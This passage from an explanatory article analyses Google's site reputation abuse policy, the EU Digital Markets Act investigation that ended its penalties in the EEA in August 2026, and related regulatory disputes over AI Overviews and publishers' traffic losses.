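Google announced the rule in March 2024, together with the one on scaled content abuse, and began enforcing it in the United States that May. At first, a publisher's own involvement counted in its favour. Guidance from June 2024, reported by Search Engine Roundtable, targeted "white-label" services that redistribute coupons mainly to manipulate rankings, and was more lenient towards publications "actively involved" in producing their coupon pages.

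In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) extended the rule to all third-party content published to exploit a site's ranking, however closely the publisher supervised it. Google also made penalties harder to escape. An owner who hid the pages from search with a noindex tag still had to reply to the manual action and explain the change. Moving the pages to another part of the same site did not solve the problem, and Google might treat it as an attempt to get around the policy.

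Google began enforcing its site reputation abuse policy in France and Germany in January 2025. Hello Partner (2025) describes two screenshots from the consultant Glenn Gabe of French results for "code lego", a search for discount codes. In December 2024, *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *Le Nouvel Obs* were at the top. A month later all three had gone, and most of the results came from the retailer. The coupon pages of *Focus*, *Bild* and *Chip* then disappeared from German results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports the same for a search for Zalando discount codes.

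The screenshots are good evidence that the rule had a large effect on rankings, but they don't show whether shoppers were better off. To find out, someone would have had to try the codes from both sets of results. A retailer knows which of its codes are valid but has little reason to advertise them to someone who might otherwise pay full price. A newspaper's coupon page might list a useful code or only expired ones.

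### Ordinary revenue or borrowed trust?

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are normal sources of income for news organisations, and that a manual action could remove a news organisation from search almost overnight. The Current reports that the German media company ActMeraki complained to the Commission in April 2025. Three European associations of newspaper and magazine publishers raised similar objections.

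*Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports complaints from Richard Reeves, who runs the Association of Online Publishers. Reeves described a publisher that dropped its outside coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and brought all the work in-house. Google still took manual action against it, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Reeves also objected that Google counted freelancers as third parties without saying how much freelance work it would accept. Publishers who had replaced staff with freelancers to save money therefore couldn't safely use them to build new commercial sections.

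If Reeves's account of the coupon publisher is right, Google used the policy to punish a publisher that had done what Google seemed to want. But Reeves represents publishers and did not name this one, so outsiders can't check how much the coupon pages had changed.

Google mainly argues that the practice deceives people. It gives the example of a dishonest payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its page. Readers think the page is the respected website's own, and Google's ranking systems treat it that way too. The lender's page also displaces a better one in the results.

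Google is right that a newspaper's reputation for journalism is little evidence that a discount code works, but this is also true when the newspaper's own staff compile the codes. A list of casinos on a medical site would benefit as much from the site's reputation if staff wrote it as if a casino marketer did, yet the site reputation policy covers only the marketer's list. The policy uses outside authorship as a sign that a page doesn't deserve its host's reputation, which can penalize outside work that deserves it and miss staff work that doesn't.

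A more serious allegation is that Google wanted the coupon business for itself. Thomas Höppner, the lawyer for the complainants, wrote that Google launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. If he is right about the timing, regulators have a reason to examine Google's internal documents. The timing alone wouldn't establish a motive, since Google had also received complaints about spam in its results.

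### The Commission's investigation

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission designated Google a gatekeeper for its search engine in September 2023.

On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened proceedings on Google's site reputation policy, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre at a Spanish university. The Commission said it had indications that Google was demoting news sites and other publishers when they included content from commercial partners. Commissioner Teresa Ribera wanted to make sure that publishers were "not losing out on important revenues", according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for demoting media publishers’ content in search results*.

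Kirkwood identifies two legal duties at issue. Article 6(12) requires Google to give businesses access to its search engine on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" general conditions, and Article 6(5) extends this to how Google ranks results. A policy that caught much real spam could still break the law if it also punished honest publishers or if Google applied it inconsistently. The Commission therefore did not have to decide whether parasite SEO is spam.

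The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, or 20% for a repeat offence. For Google's parent company, 10% would be tens of billions of dollars. The Commission aimed to finish its investigation within 12 months. Google called the investigation misguided and said it risked "rewarding bad actors".

By early May 2026 Google had proposed changes, and interested parties had until the following week to comment, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google announced the final version on August 28. In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said Google would no longer demote press publications "solely for hosting third-party content".

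Google described the same change as an adjustment to its enforcement, and third-party content alone does not violate its policy. Google's description is more accurate. The policy still exists in Europe, and Google still reviews sites under it, but a site that fails the review no longer receives a penalty there.

The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement. The 12 months ended in November 2026 with no reported fine or formal closure. Simonetta Vezzoso, a researcher at Trento University, had told Kirkwood that the case might set a precedent for how to interpret Article 6(12). Without a decision, it is still unclear how far a search provider can go in fighting spam before its conditions become unfair.

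### What changed on August 30, 2026

The new arrangement covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) and the revised policy describe a process with four steps:

1. Google detects a section of a site that may break the policy, and a person reviews it.
2. The reviewer judges whether the host controls the section enough for it to count as part of the site. Relevant evidence includes its design, its quality, who takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears on other sites. No single factor settles the question.
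3. If the section fails, Google may apply a manual action to it, which affects only searches from outside the EEA. For searches inside the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that it gradually comes to rank on its own merits.
4. Google notifies the owner, who can ask it to reconsider. It promises EEA sites a quick reply with more detailed reasons. Eligible sites that still disagree can then go to mediation.

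Google also promised to lift its earlier penalties under this policy for searches in the EEA. A penalty elsewhere does not count against a page in the EEA, and the owner doesn't have to hide the page from search. The same page can therefore rank in Berlin but be missing from search results in Boston (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*).

The invented coupon scores show how the two treatments differ. The table adds a second newspaper page, which is better than the specialist's.

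| Coupon page | Score with the host's reputation | Score if ranked separately | Under a manual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's weak page (quality 5) | 7 | 5 | Demoted or removed |
| Newspaper's good page (quality 7) | 8 | 7 | Demoted or removed |
| Specialist's page (quality 6) | 6 | 6 | Not affected |

Separate ranking puts the specialist's page above the newspaper's weak page and below its good one, which is the right order for readers. A manual action puts the specialist first in both cases. If Google can estimate a page's own quality reasonably well, the European treatment is therefore fairer to publishers and better for users.

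This approach hardly deters anyone. A publisher that fails the review loses only the ranking advantage the section gained from its host site, so it risks little by trying. Google says a separated section does not immediately lose the host's ranking signals, and it gives no timetable. Generated pages can break even after a handful of visits, so their supplier may earn plenty in the meantime.

Rijo describes separation as withdrawing a subsidy, and points out that a casino section on a university's site might rank the same either way. This is plausible for sections with no other merits.

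### Coupons, cannabis oil and cookery

Google illustrates the review with three cases:

- A publisher runs a coupon section with a specialist company. The home page links to the section, the publisher has chosen and organised the offers for its readers, and it accepts editorial responsibility and handles complaints about the codes. Google is unlikely to act, even if some of the codes are available elsewhere.
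- A famous business publication hosts an article with links to a marketplace for CBD oils, which are made from cannabis. The article has no named author or editor and no notice that it is commercial. No menu leads to it, and it duplicates the marketplace's own text. Google would probably act, but only for searches outside the EEA.
- A freelancer writes a cookery section for a news site, with interviews with celebrity chefs and affiliate links to grocers. The freelancer does similar work for other publishers, but these interviews and recipes are specific to the site, which names the freelancer and takes responsibility. Google is unlikely to act.

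The coupon case largely reverses the change of November 2024, because a publisher's involvement counts in its favour again. The cookery case addresses much of Reeves's complaint about freelancers. Google applies these criteria worldwide, so publishers in Boston also benefit, although it can still penalise them.

None of the three cases depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A text generator could help a dishonest supplier pass parts of the review, since it can imitate a magazine's style, word every copy differently, and write biographies for authors who don't exist, like those in *Sports Illustrated*. It would be harder to fake an editor who accepts responsibility for the section and deals with readers' complaints.

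Google still decides which sections of a site violate its policy. Mediation brings in someone from outside, but Google's announcement doesn't define which sites are eligible, and a mediator normally can't impose an agreement. The Commission has mainly limited what Google may do after deciding that a publisher is manipulating rankings.

### Effects on European search results

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the August change affected European results. In a widely reported statement in September 2026, Google said that changes under the DMA had caused the "largest reduction in quality" in the history of its search engine. But Schwartz (2026), in *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*, explains that this seems to refer to a different change, which gives comparison sites more prominence in results for hotels, airlines and restaurants.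 Google's earlier test, in which hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic, also concerned those results.

A good way to measure the effect would be to compare results for the same English searches in Dublin, which is inside the EEA, and London, which is outside it, before and after August 30. Austria and German-speaking Switzerland would make a similar pair. If hosted coupon pages rose in Dublin but not in London, the new policy would be the likely cause, because Google's spam updates apply in both cities. The researcher would then have to try the coupon codes to see whether shoppers gained or lost. Firms that track rankings may already have the older results the study needs.

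### Google's own use of publishers' pages

Google decides when a publisher's commercial section is spam. It also uses publishers' articles to write AI answers, which reduce visits to their sites. Publishers who lose visits need other income, and a sponsored section is one of the easier ways to get it. Google has an honest reason to fight spam, since bad results annoy its users. But it supplies about 90% of the visits that search engines send to websites, so a publisher who distrusts its judgement can't replace that traffic with visits from another search engine.

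The Commission has already found that Google favours itself in other parts of Search. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two decisions on July 23, 2026. One fined Google €460 million for displaying its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than competitors' results. The other fined it €430 million over its app store. The first decision makes publishers' suspicions more reasonable, although neither was about the site reputation policy. The Commission also said it would continue talks with Google about how to apply the first decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

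On December 9, 2025, the Commission opened a separate investigation into Google's AI answers under the EU's general competition rules (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). The Commission is concerned that Google may have used publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment and without letting them refuse (SCL, 2025, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*). It is also examining whether Google's access to web pages and YouTube videos puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

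The United Kingdom has gone further on publishers' right to refuse. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having "strategic market status", which allows the regulator to set rules for its conduct. In June 2026 Google announced a way for publishers to opt out of its AI search features, as UK regulators ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The European Commission then asked publishers about the opt-out. Their replies, due by August 28, may determine whether the opt-out satisfies the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026).

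French publishers also want to be paid. Google launched AI Overviews in France on July 22, 2026. Within three weeks, a press association had asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). At the end of October, five groups of French publishers complained to the Commission. Their complaint covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode (Burnod, 2026, *Google AI Overview*) and adds evidence from the French launch to the Commission's existing investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

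| Proceeding | Main question | Started | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Markets Act | Does the site reputation policy treat publishers fairly? | November 13, 2025 | Google ended the penalties in the EEA on August 30, 2026, and the Commission is monitoring |
| EU, Digital Markets Act | Does Google favour its own services in Search? | March 25, 2024 | €460 million fine on July 23, 2026, with talks on AI answers continuing |
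| EU, general competition rules | May Google use publishers' pages in AI answers without payment or a right to refuse? | December 9, 2025 | Complaint from five French groups in October 2026 |
| UK, digital competition regime | What rules should Google follow in search? | Designation in October 2025 | Order in June 2026 to let publishers restrict the use of their content |
| France, competition authority | Must Google pay for AI Overviews? | August 2026 | Request from a press association |

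### How much an opt-out can recover

Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment is still the best measurement of lost clicks. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, from about 610 to 380 for every 1,000 searches that triggered an Overview.

The loss across all searches is smaller, because many don't trigger an Overview. Colorlib reports that about 48% of tracked queries do. If all searches would otherwise produce the same number of clicks, the overall loss would be 0.48 × 38%, or about 18%. This is only a rough guide. A newspaper whose readers mostly search for it by name would probably lose less, and a site that answers simple questions would lose more.

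Opting out may not recover any of these clicks. Agarwal and Sen removed the whole Overview, but a publisher that opts out removes only its own pages from the sources. If ten newspapers cover a story and one opts out, Google can still write an Overview from the other nine. Readers would still click ordinary results about 380 times per 1,000 searches, and the newspaper that opted out would also lose any visits from being cited. If all ten opted out and Google showed no Overview, they would share about 610 clicks. Each newspaper may therefore prefer to stay in unless the others leave too, much like the camera sellers, who would all have been better off without manipulation.

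A newspaper with an exclusive story has more bargaining power, but perhaps not for long, because other sites will summarise the story and Google can use their summaries. This is a good argument for negotiating as a group or asking a regulator to require payment, as the French press association has done. Payment would compensate publishers even if readers never came back, though someone would have to decide how much each page contributed to an answer.

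The French launch could provide better evidence on the size of the loss for news publishers, because it has a precise date. Comparing traffic before and after July 22 would exaggerate the effect, since many French people go on holiday in late July and August. Google's August spam update also fell within the first month. The publishers would need to compare their figures with the same weeks of 2025 and with similar publishers in countries where the availability of AI Overviews did not change that summer.
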